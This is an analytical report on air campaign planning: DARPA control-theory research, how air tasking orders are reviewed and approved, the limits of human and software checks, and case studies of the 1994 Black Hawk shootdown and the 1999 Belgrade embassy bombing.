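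Wohletz, Castañon and Curry (2001), in *Closed-loop control for joint air operations*, tested the value of anticipating later decisions. Their "rollout" algorithm considers each possible current assignment, simulates the rest of the operation using a simple rule of thumb for later choices, and picks the assignment with the best predicted result. They compared it with a method that used the same rule of thumb and also replanned after each report, but calculated every plan as if no further reports would come. In a small simulated operation with limited aircraft and some targets that appeared or disappeared, the rollout algorithm did better by a statistically significant margin. Because both methods replanned and started from the same rule of thumb, the comparison is good evidence that looking ahead to future decisions helped. It does not show that the gain would hold in an order with hundreds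 of missions, each with tankers and escorts.

### The other lines of research

*The DARPA JFACC program* (Heise and Morse, 2000) lists four lines of research besides model predictive control: game theory, stochastic optimisation, discrete-event systems and emergent behaviour. In each team's main experiment, a controller directed a simulated campaign, and the controller and simulation could exchange only orders and reports. A separate contractor supplied a version of the simulation so that the researchers could not rely only on their own. This was a sensible precaution, but DARPA still let each team specify how its simulated war should behave. A controller could therefore do well because its model matched the simulation, even if neither resembled a real war.

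Game theory assumes the enemy will react. One team simulated a battle between evenly matched Blue and Red forces. Red won when Blue used a standard solution, in which neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. Blue won when it used a "leader-follower" strategy, in which it estimated what Red wanted and chose moves to influence Red's response. McCorry and Morse call this promising but do not say how many battles the team ran or how large the margin was. The approach also needs a reasonably accurate estimate of Red's aims, which a real enemy would try to hide.

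Stochastic optimisation methods, such as the rollout algorithm, look for decisions that work well on average when outcomes depend on chance. Discrete-event methods represent a campaign as a series of events, such as a take-off, a hit or the loss of an aircraft, and update the model at each one. *Modeling and agile control for a joint air operation environment* describes a simulation of this kind and its use in testing several ways of assigning missions.

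The work on emergent behaviour borrowed from insects, which leave chemical trails that others follow. Simulated units responded to similar signals using simple rules, and the researchers observed the resulting pattern. They varied the level of Red's air defences and the share of Blue's effort devoted to suppressing them, and recorded how many Red forces got into Blue's territory. The outcome improved sharply once Blue's share passed 30 per cent, but only modestly after that. McCorry and Morse conclude that a commander should stay above the threshold but has plenty of freedom beyond it. The 30 per cent figure is specific to that simulated war, however, and they concede that many of the program's models were still crude.

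Another team made a previously unmanageable optimisation problem solvable in reasonable time by splitting it into smaller ones that computers could solve separately. A different team reduced the data passed up to senior commanders by a factor of 10 to 100. Such summaries would save commanders a lot of reading, but McCorry and Morse warn that different levels of command could end up with inconsistent pictures of the war.

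All these results come from simulations, and McCorry and Morse wrote halfway through an 18-month phase. The work continued for some time afterwards. *Model Predictive Risk Control of Military Operations* (Jelinek, 2002), by a Honeywell researcher, describes a project for the program that examined, among other things, how small a task force could be and still do its job.

The control theory teams produced research papers and experimental software, but no system for an AOC. SRI's earlier CPEF also stayed in research, where two other DARPA programs planned to reuse parts of it, one for managing reconnaissance and one for small ground units. A planner from the ARPA–Rome initiative did appear in EFX 98, a large Air Force experiment in 1998. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Joint Experiment in Expeditionary Force*, another system developed during that experiment later helped redirect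 an airborne B-1 bomber crew to a new target during the 1999 war over Kosovo. That system passed on new intelligence, so its use is not evidence that software had replanned the campaign.

### From adviser to automatic pilot

Heise and Morse name four ways commanders might use this research. The table shows the likely division of work in each, based on the functions McCorry and Morse describe.

| Concept | What the software does | What people do |
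|---|---|---|
| Online sensitivity analysis | Shows how much the result would change if a decision or an assumption changed | Make the plan and decide which differences matter |
| State estimation and prediction | Estimates the present situation and predicts how it will develop | Judge the prediction and choose what to do |
| Tracking and adaptive control | Compares events with the prediction, warns of large differences and calculates a correction | Set the acceptable range, investigate warnings and accept or reject corrections |
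| Fully autonomous operation | Observes, calculates new taskings and sends them out | Set the goals and limits, and intervene if necessary |

The first two concepts fit easily into the existing cycle because people still write and approve the plan. The finding about 30 per cent is an example of sensitivity analysis, and it could help a planner who never let the software assign aircraft. McCorry and Morse thought that prediction and warnings might be useful even if nobody used the controllers as "automatic pilots".

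Tracking is harder to classify, because software that warns of a problem can easily go on to fix it. Suppose a software controller predicts the loss of one aircraft in 200 sorties, but four are lost. It can alert the commander, propose safer routes or change the routes itself. Whether people are still in control depends on which of these the staff has authorised. CPEF could run automatically from start to finish, but Myers thought software would never completely replace human judgement in high-level decisions and designed CPEF so that users could direct planning and repairs.

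McCorry and Morse wanted commanders to spend their time "commanding rather than controlling". Full autonomy would fit that aim if a commander could express everything important as a goal, but they admit that doing so was a major obstacle. Most of the controllers needed a value for every target and a penalty for every loss, and nobody had settled who would assign those numbers or how to derive them from a commander's intentions.

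### Approving a plan that keeps changing

When software constantly revises a plan, it is hard for anyone to approve a finished version. McCorry and Morse contrast a system that replans every 24 hours with one that replans every three. An AOC normally sends out its order 12 hours before the flying day. Software that replanned every three hours would replace that order four times by the time the flying day began. A staff that took six hours to review each version would always be two versions behind.

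A continuously changing plan can still be reviewed, because software can save any version with the time it was made, and crews need firm instructions before they take off. A staff could freeze each mission four hours before take-off and approve it then. If an order has 700 missions spread evenly over 24 hours, the staff would review about 88 every three hours, which is far easier than reading the whole order at once. But missions in one three-hour block affect those in the next. A reviewer could approve 88 missions that are each sound without noticing that together they use fuel needed for an attack that evening.

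The traditional cycle did not produce a final document either. In 1991, the staff in Riyadh kept changing orders after sending them out. AIAI and ISX report that staffs in the 1990s began choosing weapons before the JFACC had approved the target list because they had no time to wait. Continuous replanning would make such changes more frequent and could also keep a better record of them.

The research suggests several things a commander could approve instead of a complete plan, but neither Myers nor McCorry and Morse report a trial in which officers approved successive versions of a plan.

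The simplest option is for the commander to approve the goals. Under the process that AIAI and ISX describe, the JFACC already approves a ranked and sequenced set of objectives. Most of the controllers would also need numerical values, but one team in the DARPA JFACC program worked on games in which a commander only has to say which of two outcomes is better. In another method, the commander specifies a desired end state and the software looks for the plan most likely to reach it. The commander then doesn't have to assign a value to each target, but the software may choose a plan with heavy losses unless the end state includes the aircraft that must survive.

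A commander could also approve limits, such as a sector that aircraft may not enter or a minimum number of fighters in reserve. Software can check these limits in every version of the plan. Myers gives examples of instructions that would work this way, including one to delay all missions in a sector by 24 hours, although SRI had not yet built that function. A limit can also require the software to pause for a human decision, for instance when losses exceed a set level. Limits protect only against foreseen dangers, and a plan can satisfy every limit and still be poor.

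If the commander has already approved one version, the staff could review only the changes. CPEF suited this approach because it was designed to leave unaffected parts of a plan unchanged. Before SRI added that ability, a user who changed one instruction got an entirely new plan and could not be sure that the parts already approved had survived. Reading 35 altered missions is much easier than reading 700. But if each of eight daily revisions altered a random 5 per cent of the missions, about a third would have changed by the end of the day, and nobody would have reviewed the new plan as a whole. An unchanged mission may also need review if it relied on a tanker or an escort that has moved.

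Finally, a commander could approve alternatives before they are needed. ISI's *beyond chess deep green models rapid change for combat commanders* describes Deep Green, a later DARPA program that aimed to predict several possible futures and present commanders with decisions early. An air staff might approve one plan for clear weather and another for cloud, and let the software switch between them. This gives people time to read both plans, but the number of plans grows quickly as uncertainties are added. Five independent yes-or-no uncertainties produce 32 combinations, too many for a staff that struggles to read one order to review.

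## How people check an order too long to read

Suppose an order contains 2,500 sorties and one person tries to read all of it during the six-hour production stage. That leaves 8.6 seconds for each sortie. If the aircraft fly in pairs and each pair shares an entry, the reader has 17 seconds per entry, or about two seconds for each of the eight fields in the invented entry for mission 2417. The reader would actually have less time, because the production team spends the same six hours writing the order.

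Ten readers who share the sorties equally have 86 seconds for each one. But many faults involve two sorties, and 2,500 sorties make about 3.1 million pairs (2,500 × 2,499 ÷ 2). If the readers divide the order at random, each gets 250 sorties, or about 31,000 pairs. Together they see about 311,000 pairs, a tenth of the total. No reader sees both sorties in the other nine-tenths. Faults that involve three sorties are even harder to find. If three flights together expect more fuel than their tanker can give, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that the same reader has all three.

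Sorting the order first leaves far fewer pairs of sorties to compare. If 100 tankers each refuel 25 sorties, a reader who sorts by tanker has 300 pairs to compare per tanker, or 30,000 in all. But sorting by tanker scatters the missions of each package, so someone else has to sort the order again by package, and others by identification code, target and airspace. AOC staffs likewise rely on partial checks, each of which misses some errors.

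### Who checks and who approves

Under the U.S. Air Force's manual for operations centers, *Operational Procedures-Air Operations Center (AOC)/Operations Center (OC)* (2024), different people check and approve each product.

| Product | Who checks it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft JIPTL | Targeting Effects Team, which must link every target to an objective | Chief of Combat Plans, before submission |
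| MAAP | MAAP team, before it exports the missions to TBMCS; chief of Combat Plans | JFACC |
| ACO | Airspace managers | Airspace managers, on behalf of the commander responsible for airspace |
| SPINS | Experts on each subject, who validate their own passages | Whoever the AOC's local procedures name |
| Air tasking order | ATO Production Team | JFACC, indirectly, by approving the MAAP |
| Changes after release | Duty officers for the missions affected | Chief of Combat Operations or the senior offensive duty officer |

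The JFACC approves the attack plan before the production team writes the order. That team, led by a major or lieutenant colonel, is also responsible for the order's quality control. Its database manager, a sergeant, maintains the records of friendly forces that many of the entries depend on.

The U.S. Air Force also assigns two coordinators to each order, who follow it from strategy to assessment. They attend the main planning meetings, work through a checklist and settle problems that no single team handles. An AOC works on five orders at any time, so it needs ten coordinators. A coordinator might have prevented the mix-up at H-3 airfield in 1991, when planners changed the attack plan and apparently nobody told the office writing the order. But the two coordinators work opposite 12-hour shifts, so only one is on duty at a time. One person can track the main decisions in an order of 2,500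 sorties, but not every entry.

### How long the checks take

In 2005 Conner, Lambertson and Roberson, three majors at the Air Force Institute of Technology, looked for the bottlenecks in this process in *Analyzing the Air Operations Center (AOC) Air Tasking Order (ATO) Process*. They could not find a complete timeline, so they built one from a draft Air Force tactics publication and interviews with AOC instructors and planners. The publication covered target selection in detail, but they found its account of order production, the stage that includes the final check, "nebulous and lacking detail".

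Conner and colleagues used a method from manufacturing called the Theory of Constraints. It is based on the idea that a factory can produce no faster than its slowest machine, so managers should find that machine and improve it first. The researchers treated each planning step as a machine. For a war of 600 sorties a day, they entered the steps, their durations and the number of staff into project-planning software, then added up the work on five overlapping orders. They assumed that every post was filled, everyone was trained and all the computers worked.

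| Hours before execution | Check | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 50 | Review of the targets that each service nominates | 3 hours |
| 48 to 39 | Five reviews of the draft JIPTL, the last by the JFACC | 9 hours, including preparation |
| About 24 | Briefing at which the JFACC approves the MAAP | 1 hour |
| 18 to 16 | Merging the services' plans and validating the result | 2 hours |
| 14 to 12 | Final review and quality control of the order | 2 hours |

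The target list gets five reviews in nine hours, and the finished order gets one review in two hours. This is reasonable if the worst mistake is to attack something unlawful or unimportant, because lawyers and senior officers can stop that early. But most call signs, codes and refuelling details are added later, so only the last checks can cover them. The schedule's notation implies that one person does the final review, although this may just be the software's default. A single reader would have 12 seconds per sortie at 600 sorties a day, and less than three seconds at 2,500.

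Conner and colleagues found that the demand for staff peaked at or just before six events, which matched the bottlenecks that instructors had described:

- publication of the air operations directive
- development of the target nominations
- merging of the nominations
- the briefing at which the JFACC approves the target list
- the briefing at which the JFACC approves the attack plan
- publication of the order.

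At their peaks, the MAAP team's main planning shift and the ATO Production Team each needed twice as many people as they had. On the planning shift, the same 20 people are scheduled to hold planning meetings and prepare a progress briefing between 34 and 30 hours before execution, so time spent on the briefing is lost to planning. Conner and colleagues attribute the ATO Production Team's peak to an overlap between importing data for one order and inspecting the attack plan for another. However, their own schedule puts those two jobs one after the other, so the doubling may come from how they added up the hours.

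A late directive delays the target list, which delays the attack plan, although later teams can make up some of the time by working faster. The final review is probably most at risk from these delays, because it comes last and the squadrons are waiting for the order.

Conner and colleagues also recommend cutting some of the reviews. After the first check of the draft target list, the schedule has a legal and coalition review, a meeting of the services' representatives and a meeting of senior planners. They call these three largely redundant and would replace them with a single meeting. That would free several hours, but they did not count the faults found at each stage, so it is unclear whether the third catches anything the first two missed.

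The study describes all its times as notional. They are planned durations taken from the publication, not measurements of a staff at work, so the study is better evidence of where checks need the same people than of how long each check takes.

### What the commander approves

A one-hour briefing on 2,500 sorties allows 1.4 seconds for each, so the officer who leads the MAAP team has to summarise the plan, and the JFACC approves the summary. A summary suits the questions that only a commander can answer, such as whether the day's attacks fit the campaign and whether the likely losses are acceptable. But the JFACC cannot approve details that do not exist yet, or know whether the production team will copy the plan correctly.

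A summary can also leave out the choices made in planning. In the example of three targets and one tanker, a commander who saw only the attacks on B and C would have no reason to look for the extra fuel needed to attack A and B instead.

The U.S. Air Force has a partial remedy for omitted targets. The MAAP team must give the head of the Targeting Effects Team a list of the targets for which it could not provide a mission, and the Targeting Effects Team considers that list when it chooses later targets. The list would therefore record the omission of target A, and the staff could reconsider A for a later day. The commander could reconsider today's plan only if someone included the list in the briefing.

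### Specialists check their own parts

An expert can check a small part of the order much faster than a general reader. In the Combat Operations Division, duty officers may each cover one type of aircraft, such as the F-16 or the KC-135 tanker. The U.S. Air Force expects them to know the weapons, main and backup targets, tankers, fuel and jamming support of every mission they cover. An F-16 specialist would quickly notice if the order assigned the aircraft a weapon it cannot carry.

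Specialists are more likely to miss faults that span more than one job. If three flights of different types together expect too much fuel from one tanker, only the tanker officer is well placed to notice. Other faults may be nobody's job to catch. Suppose a strike planner assumes the jamming aircraft will stay until 10:00, while the officer for those aircraft assumes the strike will be over by 09:45. Each plan is sensible on its own, so someone has to compare the two to find the fault.

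A specialist also needs the right information. Airspace managers use software to look for conflicts between reserved areas, but according to the manual, they cannot find a conflict if nobody has entered one of the areas. If an artillery unit never requests its firing zone, for example, the airspace plan will show no conflict with it. The managers also cannot show the front line or the army's boundaries for artillery fire unless the army's liaison team supplies them.

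Airspace managers can issue the airspace control order once every conflict has been resolved or someone has accepted the risk. This is sensible in a crowded theatre, where a rule against any overlap might ground useful missions. But a squadron that later notices two overlapping areas may not know whether the air operations centre accepted the risk or missed the overlap.

### Warnings, samples and scans

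Validity checks in TBMCS and similar software let the staff concentrate on the entries that break a rule. This works only if there are few enough warnings to review. Suppose a rule compares every pair of sorties in an order of 2,500 and raises a false alarm for one pair in 10,000. That is about 312 false alarms, or 23 seconds each for one person in a two-hour review. Loosening the rule to reduce false alarms may also remove some real warnings. The staff may also come to assume that any entry without a warning is correct.

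Checking a random sample avoids relying on the software's rules. Suppose that 25 of the 2,500 sorties contain an error that a careful reader would recognise. A sample of 100 has about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one, but on average it includes only one and leaves the other 24 in the order. Sampling is even worse for finding conflicts between sorties, because 100 sorties make only 4,950 pairs, or 0.16 per cent of the pairs in the order.

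Sampling works best for faults that affect many entries. If somebody has mixed up local and universal time, so that every refuelling is three hours out, almost any sample will reveal it. A sample can also help a staff decide whether an order needs more work. If ten of the first 100 entries are wrong, many of the others probably are too, and it may be better to delay the order than to issue it with those errors.

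Staff can also scan the whole order for anything unusual. According to *Intelligent Pairing Assistant (IPA) Air Operations Center (AOC) Decision Aid*, a product description from the software company Stottler Henke, the MAAP Toolkit displays missions in tables, graphs, timelines and maps. A target with two digits of its longitude reversed may appear far out at sea on the map, and a timeline makes it obvious when an escort arrives an hour after its bombers. But scanning doesn't reveal a wrong value that looks normal. If the coordinates belong to the next bridge along the river, the map shows a bridge near the other targets, as a planner expects.

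It is unclear how much AOC staffs use samples or scans. The U.S. Air Force manual requires quality control but leaves much of the detail to a separate tactics publication and to each unit's procedures.

### What the squadrons can catch

When the order arrives, squadrons look for their own missions. They know things the AOC may not, such as which aircraft broke down overnight and which pilots are qualified to use a given weapon. If a target needs an unusual load, the AOC may give the target to another unit after a call from the squadron, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco.

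Even picking out the relevant parts by hand takes time. Mission commanders preparing at Red Flag, a large US Air Force exercise, spend about 90 minutes printing the order, reading it and copying what they need onto whiteboards, according to *Emerging Innovations for Next Generation Mission Planning and Debrief* (Gluck, Ziegler and colleagues, 2019).

Crews have a strong reason to check their own entries, since they will have to fly them, and much less reason to read anyone else's. The crews of LARCH 21 can confirm that ELM 60 is due to refuel them at 08:50, but they may not look for other flights scheduled to refuel from the same tanker. They may ask why they are attacking a bridge, but they are unlikely to know which target the planners left out to make room for it.

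Missing entries are harder for a squadron to notice than wrong ones. If the squadron offered 16 sorties and the order uses 12, the air operations center may be holding the other four in reserve or may have lost an entry, and the squadron has to call to find out which.

When the AOC gets no call from a squadron, it can't tell whether the squadron found no faults or didn't look. The production team collects receipts for the order where it can, but a receipt shows only that the order arrived. A call may also come too late. If a crew finds a fault six hours after the order arrives and is due to take off six hours later, the AOC has six hours to find another tanker, tell everyone affected and let them replan. For a mission late in the flying day, it has up to a day longer.

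### Changes after release

Once the order is out, the Combat Operations Division must correct any faults by issuing changes. The duty officer for the mission works out the options and recommends one. Under the U.S. Air Force's procedures, that officer must coordinate the change with every duty officer, service liaison, controlling agency and wing it affects. The chief of Combat Operations considers the state of the battle and the commander's guidance before approving it. If a change departs or appears to depart from that guidance, the chief may need to speak directly to the JFACC. A junior technician enters the approved change in the database.

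Targets that appear at short notice get separate checks. A targeting officer verifies the coordinates, helps choose the weapon and looks for dangers to civilians. Technicians then check the target against the commander's objectives and the rules of engagement, which state when crews may use force. These checks resemble the earlier reviews of the target list, but staff have much less time to do them.

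The procedure depends on the duty officer knowing who is affected by a change. For instance, if the officer who moves LARCH 21's attack forgets to tell its controller, the chief may approve a change that looks complete but isn't. Frequent changes make this more likely. The staff apparently logged 58 changes to one order in 1991, which would average one every 25 minutes over a day.

Changes also create more than one version of the order. One squadron may have the new attack time while another still plans to escort the bombers at the old one, so the AOC has to make sure every affected unit has received each change.

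The chief of Combat Operations must report significant problems to the Combat Plans Division so that later orders improve. These reports can help planners correct a bad habit, such as sending too many flights to one tanker, but only if somebody noticed the problem. If an attack fails because the target was wrong and the crew reports only bad weather, the planners may repeat the mistake the next day.

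### Programs that narrow or check the plan

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Southern California built INSPECT, a program that checked air campaign plans for flaws. Such a program can be useful long before the order exists. For example, it might flag a plan that aims for air superiority but contains no task against the enemy's airfields. It could not check call signs or refuelling slots at that stage, because nobody would have assigned them yet.

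The Intelligent Pairing Assistant, which works inside the MAAP Toolkit, reduces the number of missions a planner has to read when handling a request for intelligence, such as photographs of a road. The AOC may be able to give the job to an aircraft already due to fly nearby instead of sending a drone. Stottler Henke, which developed the program with advice from AOC instructors, writes that hurried planners often overlook such opportunities. The program filters the planned missions, highlights those most likely to meet the request and displays their details graphically. The planner then chooses among them.

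Highlighting suitable missions could save planners a lot of reading. If a plan contains 400 missions and the program highlights five, the planner can compare those five carefully. But the best mission may not be among them, perhaps because somebody recorded the wrong camera for that aircraft, and a planner who looks only at the five will not find out. Stottler Henke reports no measurements of the time saved or of how often the program misses a suitable mission.

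Metis, a prototype from the Air Force Research Laboratory, comes into use after the AOC has released the order. It helps the people who plan the individual missions, who may be at different bases. Gluck and colleagues describe a set of programs that share one database:

1. A parser reads the order and puts each mission into a table and on a map.
2. A second program reads the SPINS and the ACO, picks out the sentences that matter for planning and turns them into rules.
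3. A plan generator works backwards from each target and attack time to calculate routes, altitudes and the time at which each aircraft should leave its parking place.
4. A validator checks each change that a planner makes. It compares the new plan with the rules and looks for conflicts between flights. If it finds a problem, it flags the problem and suggests a solution.

Metis also makes changes easier to review. When somebody edits the main table, an orange mark stays on the cell until an authorised person, such as the mission commander, approves the edit. The reviewer can see who made the change and does not have to search the whole plan for it.

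The second program lets the validator check flights against the prose of the SPINS, but Gluck and colleagues do not claim that it captures every rule. If the program misses a sentence that forbids flights below 5,000 feet near a town, the validator will accept a flight there at 3,000 feet. The planner sees the same approval as for a safe flight and can find the error only by reading the SPINS.

Metis also starts from the order, so if the order has the wrong coordinates, the generator will plan an efficient route to the wrong place.

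Gluck and colleagues tested Metis at Red Flag in 2019. An expert who had planned missions at earlier Red Flags received a short introduction to the system, then used it to plan one offensive and one defensive mission. The exercise's own staff planned the same missions in the usual way. On average, the expert finished a first complete draft 130 minutes sooner. Much of the saving probably came from the parser, which took a few seconds to do the printing, reading and copying that usually took about 90 minutes.

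One expert and two missions are too few to give a reliable figure. The expert was also working alongside the exercise and did not have to get dozens of other people to agree to the plan. Still, the time saved on copying is easy to believe, because copying by hand is slow and computers do it well. Mission commanders could use that time to review the plan.

In an earlier test, researchers compared the plan generator's output with plans by experts. Most of its entries were as similar to the experts' entries as the experts' entries were to one another. This suggests that it produces plausible plans, but a plausible plan can still contain a conflict, and experts can share the same mistake. To measure how well Metis checks a plan, researchers would have to put known faults into one and count how many the validator found, but Gluck and colleagues report no such count.

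## Errors that passed review

Four episodes between 1994 and 2002 illustrate different ways in which a fault can get past the people who check an air operation.

| Type of fault | Case | Why a check could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents disagree or leave something out | Shootdown of two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, 1994 | Each entry is acceptable when read alone |
| A well-formed plan contains false information | Bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | Reviewers compare the error with copies of itself |
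| Separate orders cover the same airspace | NATO and US-only orders over Kosovo, 1999 | Each staff can check only the order it sees |
| Information does not reach the crew | Bombing of Canadian troops at Tarnak Farm, Afghanistan, 2002 | Staffs check documents, not what crews know |

People chose the targets and missions in all four cases, although staffs already used software such as CTAPS to build and send orders. The cases are therefore evidence about the limits of review, not about automated generation. An automatic planner could repeat most of the faults, because it would start from the same lists, codes and coordinates.

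### Helicopters without flight times

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. All four aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, a coalition mission to protect Iraq's Kurds. The mission barred Iraqi aircraft from a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. An Air Force accident board took testimony from 137 witnesses. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reviews the board's work and corrects some of it.

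This order was short enough to read. A typical day's package had 30 to 40 fighters and fewer supporting aircraft, so a reader who spent five minutes on each fighter would have finished the fighters in about three hours. The order listed times and identification codes for most flights. For the helicopters, it said only "as required" in place of times, because the Army could not be sure of their schedule.

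Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, explain why the air staff had no better information to enter. The weekly helicopter schedule the Army sent lacked the detail planners needed. Daily updates arrived too late for the next day's order, and nobody had set up a procedure for passing them to the air staff. The helicopter unit had sent no one to the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

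The missing times mattered because the ACO, in this operation a two-volume set of procedures for all aircrews, required fighters to search the no-fly zone with radar before any other coalition aircraft entered. The helicopters had an official exemption because they flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. On 14 April the helicopters entered about an hour before the F-15s. A fighter pilot who had read both documents carefully would still have expected no friendly aircraft there.

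A reviewer could have found this conflict by comparing the two documents. Under the ACO, the fighters go first, but "as required" allows the helicopters to fly at any time. A program that compares times would probably have missed the conflict because the helicopters' entry contained no time. The program could treat "as required" as meaning all day, but it would then raise the same warning every morning, and the staff might soon learn to ignore it.

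### The identification codes

The F-15s could query another aircraft's transponder with several kinds of signal, called modes. The helicopters' transponders used three of them in the no-fly zone.

| Signal | Instructions | What the helicopters sent | What the F-15 pilots reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode I, 32 possible codes | Code 42 outside the zone and 52 inside | 42, the wrong code | No reply |
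| Mode II, 4,096 possible codes | A code for each aircraft, listed in the order | The correct codes | They had planned to use Modes I and IV |
| Mode IV, encrypted | Matching settings in both aircraft | Unknown | A friendly reply for about a second, then none |

The pilots' plan also differed from the ACO, which named Modes II and IV as the main ways to identify friendly aircraft in the zone. In the briefing before take-off, the lead pilot specified Modes I and IV, leaving out Mode II, for which the helicopters had the correct codes.

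The accident board's president concluded that the fighters received no Mode I reply because the helicopters were using the wrong Mode I code. GAO calls this conclusion an error. A later Air Force analysis found that, on some of the settings the lead pilot described, his equipment should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever the code. A nearby radar aircraft was receiving both signals from the helicopters while the F-15 pilots reported neither. Neither the Air Force nor GAO could explain the difference. Leveson and colleagues say the Air Force finding concerned Mode IV, but GAO says it concerned Modes I and II.

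The wrong code was still a sign of poor coordination. Other Black Hawk pilots said they routinely kept using the outside code after they flew into the zone, and that nobody had told them to change it. Reviewing the order would not have revealed this habit, because both codes were valid and the pilots made the mistake in the cockpit. A controller who compared the codes on a radar screen with those in the documents could have noticed it on any earlier flight.

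Leveson and colleagues report that the ACO also omitted Black Hawks from a list that governed radio use. The F-15s had new jam-resistant radios, and their pilots had to switch to an ordinary mode for the types of aircraft on the list. Like the listed aircraft, the Black Hawks lacked the new radios. They were also on a different frequency, so their crews could not hear the fighters discussing them. In October 1993, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radars onto them and that they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighters. They received suitable radios only after the shootdown.

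### How much the inquiries blamed the order

Several people could still have prevented the attack after the order went out. The crew of the radar aircraft, an AWACS, knew that the helicopters had left Zakhu and were flying further into the zone. The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown contacts to the crew, but nobody on the AWACS mentioned the helicopters. The ACO required the pilots to report an unidentified aircraft to a senior officer on the AWACS, who had the authority to stop the attack, but they did not. The lead pilot looked at the helicopters for three or four seconds and mistook them for Iraqi Hinds. His wingman looked for two or three seconds and did not say that he had failed to identify them.

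GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident*, the printed edition of the same report, includes the board president's opinion that a chain of events led from unclear guidance at headquarters to the pilots' mistakes. The air tasking order was part of that chain. The headquarters staff and the air staff neither asked for nor received timely details of the helicopter flights, so they published the order with "little detailed information" about them. A separate Air Force task force of more than 120 people named only two failures by individual crews, the AWACS crew's inaccurate picture of the airspace and the pilots' misidentification. An official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 separate mistakes.

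These findings are consistent if the order was one safeguard among several. Flight times in the order would have given the F-15 pilots a reason to doubt that the helicopters were Iraqi. The AWACS crew could have given them the same reason by radio, and more accurately, since a printed time can be wrong by an hour. Omitting the flight times therefore made the accident more likely but was not enough to cause it.

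Commanders began adding helicopter flight times to the order within a day of the shootdown. The speed of this change suggests that uncertain schedules had never been a good reason to omit the times entirely. An entry such as "between 09:00 and 13:00" would have been enough to warn a fighter pilot. Commanders also required spoken confirmation, before each aircraft entered the zone, that its Mode IV signal worked, which tested the equipment as well as the paperwork.

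### The wrong building in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav military supply agency, about 300 metres away. The targeting documents agreed with one another, but all of them were wrong. The CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), testimony to Congress by the agency's director, George Tenet, traces the mistake from the first nomination to the strike.

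Intelligence officers began considering the headquarters as a target in March. They had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a bomber needs coordinates. In mid-April they consulted three maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997, none of which identified the headquarters. One officer then picked the embassy using intersection and resection, methods soldiers learn for finding a distant point on a map. These normally involve drawing lines from or to known landmarks and seeing where the lines cross. They give only an approximate position, which may be good enough for a patrol but is unsafe for choosing between neighbouring buildings.

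The target then went through several checks.

| Check | What it relied on | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Three CIA meetings on the nomination | The officer's location for the building | Nobody explained or questioned how he had found it |
| Search for embassies, hospitals and similar sites nearby | Several intelligence and military databases | All that listed the embassy had it about four miles away, where it had been before 1996 |
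| Satellite image | Visible signs of the building's use | It showed no flag, seal or other marking |
| Reviews by US European Command and the Joint Staff | Coordinates in a database | An analyst had entered them from the same nomination |

Tenet calls the last check circular. The reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those in the database, but both came from the same mistake. Suppose an analyst puts one building in 20 in the wrong place. If a second, equally careful analyst works independently, both will misplace one building in 400, usually in different wrong places. If the second analyst only looks up the first one's answer, the error rate stays at one in 20, no matter how many offices repeat the check.

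The nomination also lacked any warning that the location was approximate, so reviewers at the two headquarters assumed it was accurate and had little reason to check it again. A sentence saying "position estimated from street maps" would probably have helped more than another approval. Software could require entries for the method and its likely error, and reject a target for precision bombing if the method was unsuitable, but this would still depend on honest entries.

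### The doubts that came too late

One intelligence officer suspected a mistake. He learned of the nomination by chance, because it was outside his normal work, and remembered information from a few years earlier that placed the headquarters a block away. On 4 May he telephoned an officer responsible for the target at the task force in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found more evidence that he was right, but he did not manage to pass it on before leaving for training on 6 May.

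He returned on the afternoon of 7 May and found the target on that night's list. He could not reach the officer he had called before, and another officer in Naples told him that the bomber was already on its way. The people in Europe said afterwards that they thought he meant the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the supply agency. Nobody on the call knew the building was an embassy, and the strike went ahead.

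Somebody with independent knowledge reviewed the target and found the fault three days before the attack. The review failed because a doubt raised by telephone did not change the target's status. If the first call had put the target on hold until somebody resolved the discrepancy, the officer's absence would have delayed the strike instead of letting it proceed. Such a rule would let anyone delay an urgent attack with a weak objection, but this headquarters was a fixed building that planners had been considering since March.

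### Why the database was only part of the problem

Official accounts put much of the blame on the outdated databases. In June 1999 a senior US diplomat presented the American explanation to the Chinese government, and the State Department later released the text (*Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, Pickering 1999). FAS's *May 2000 News* (2000), a collection on government secrecy, includes a report that Pentagon reviews found no mistake more critical than the failure to update a targeting database. Tenet calls the databases the "critical linchpin" and says that a correct record of the embassy would have exposed the error.

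Tenet is probably right about this strike, but only because the wrong building happened to be an embassy. If the officer had picked an ordinary office block 300 metres from the headquarters, a perfect list of embassies and hospitals would not have revealed the mistake, so the unsuitable method for finding the target was the more basic fault. Tenet was also defending the agency that had chosen the target. It was the only one the CIA picked in the whole campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). By Tenet's account, the agency had no written procedures for the officers involved.

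American officials had visited the new embassy, some CIA employees knew where it was, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its address. Nobody consulted those employees about the target or copied the address into the database, which analysts had built to catalogue targets, not places to avoid. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite Belgrade among the mistakes that persist despite large staffs and rigorous processes, and see promise in software that can find patterns and anomalies people miss. A program that searched old reports for every mention of a site might have found the 1997 address. It would have needed access to that report and a way to match a street address to a building, the step at which the officer had failed.

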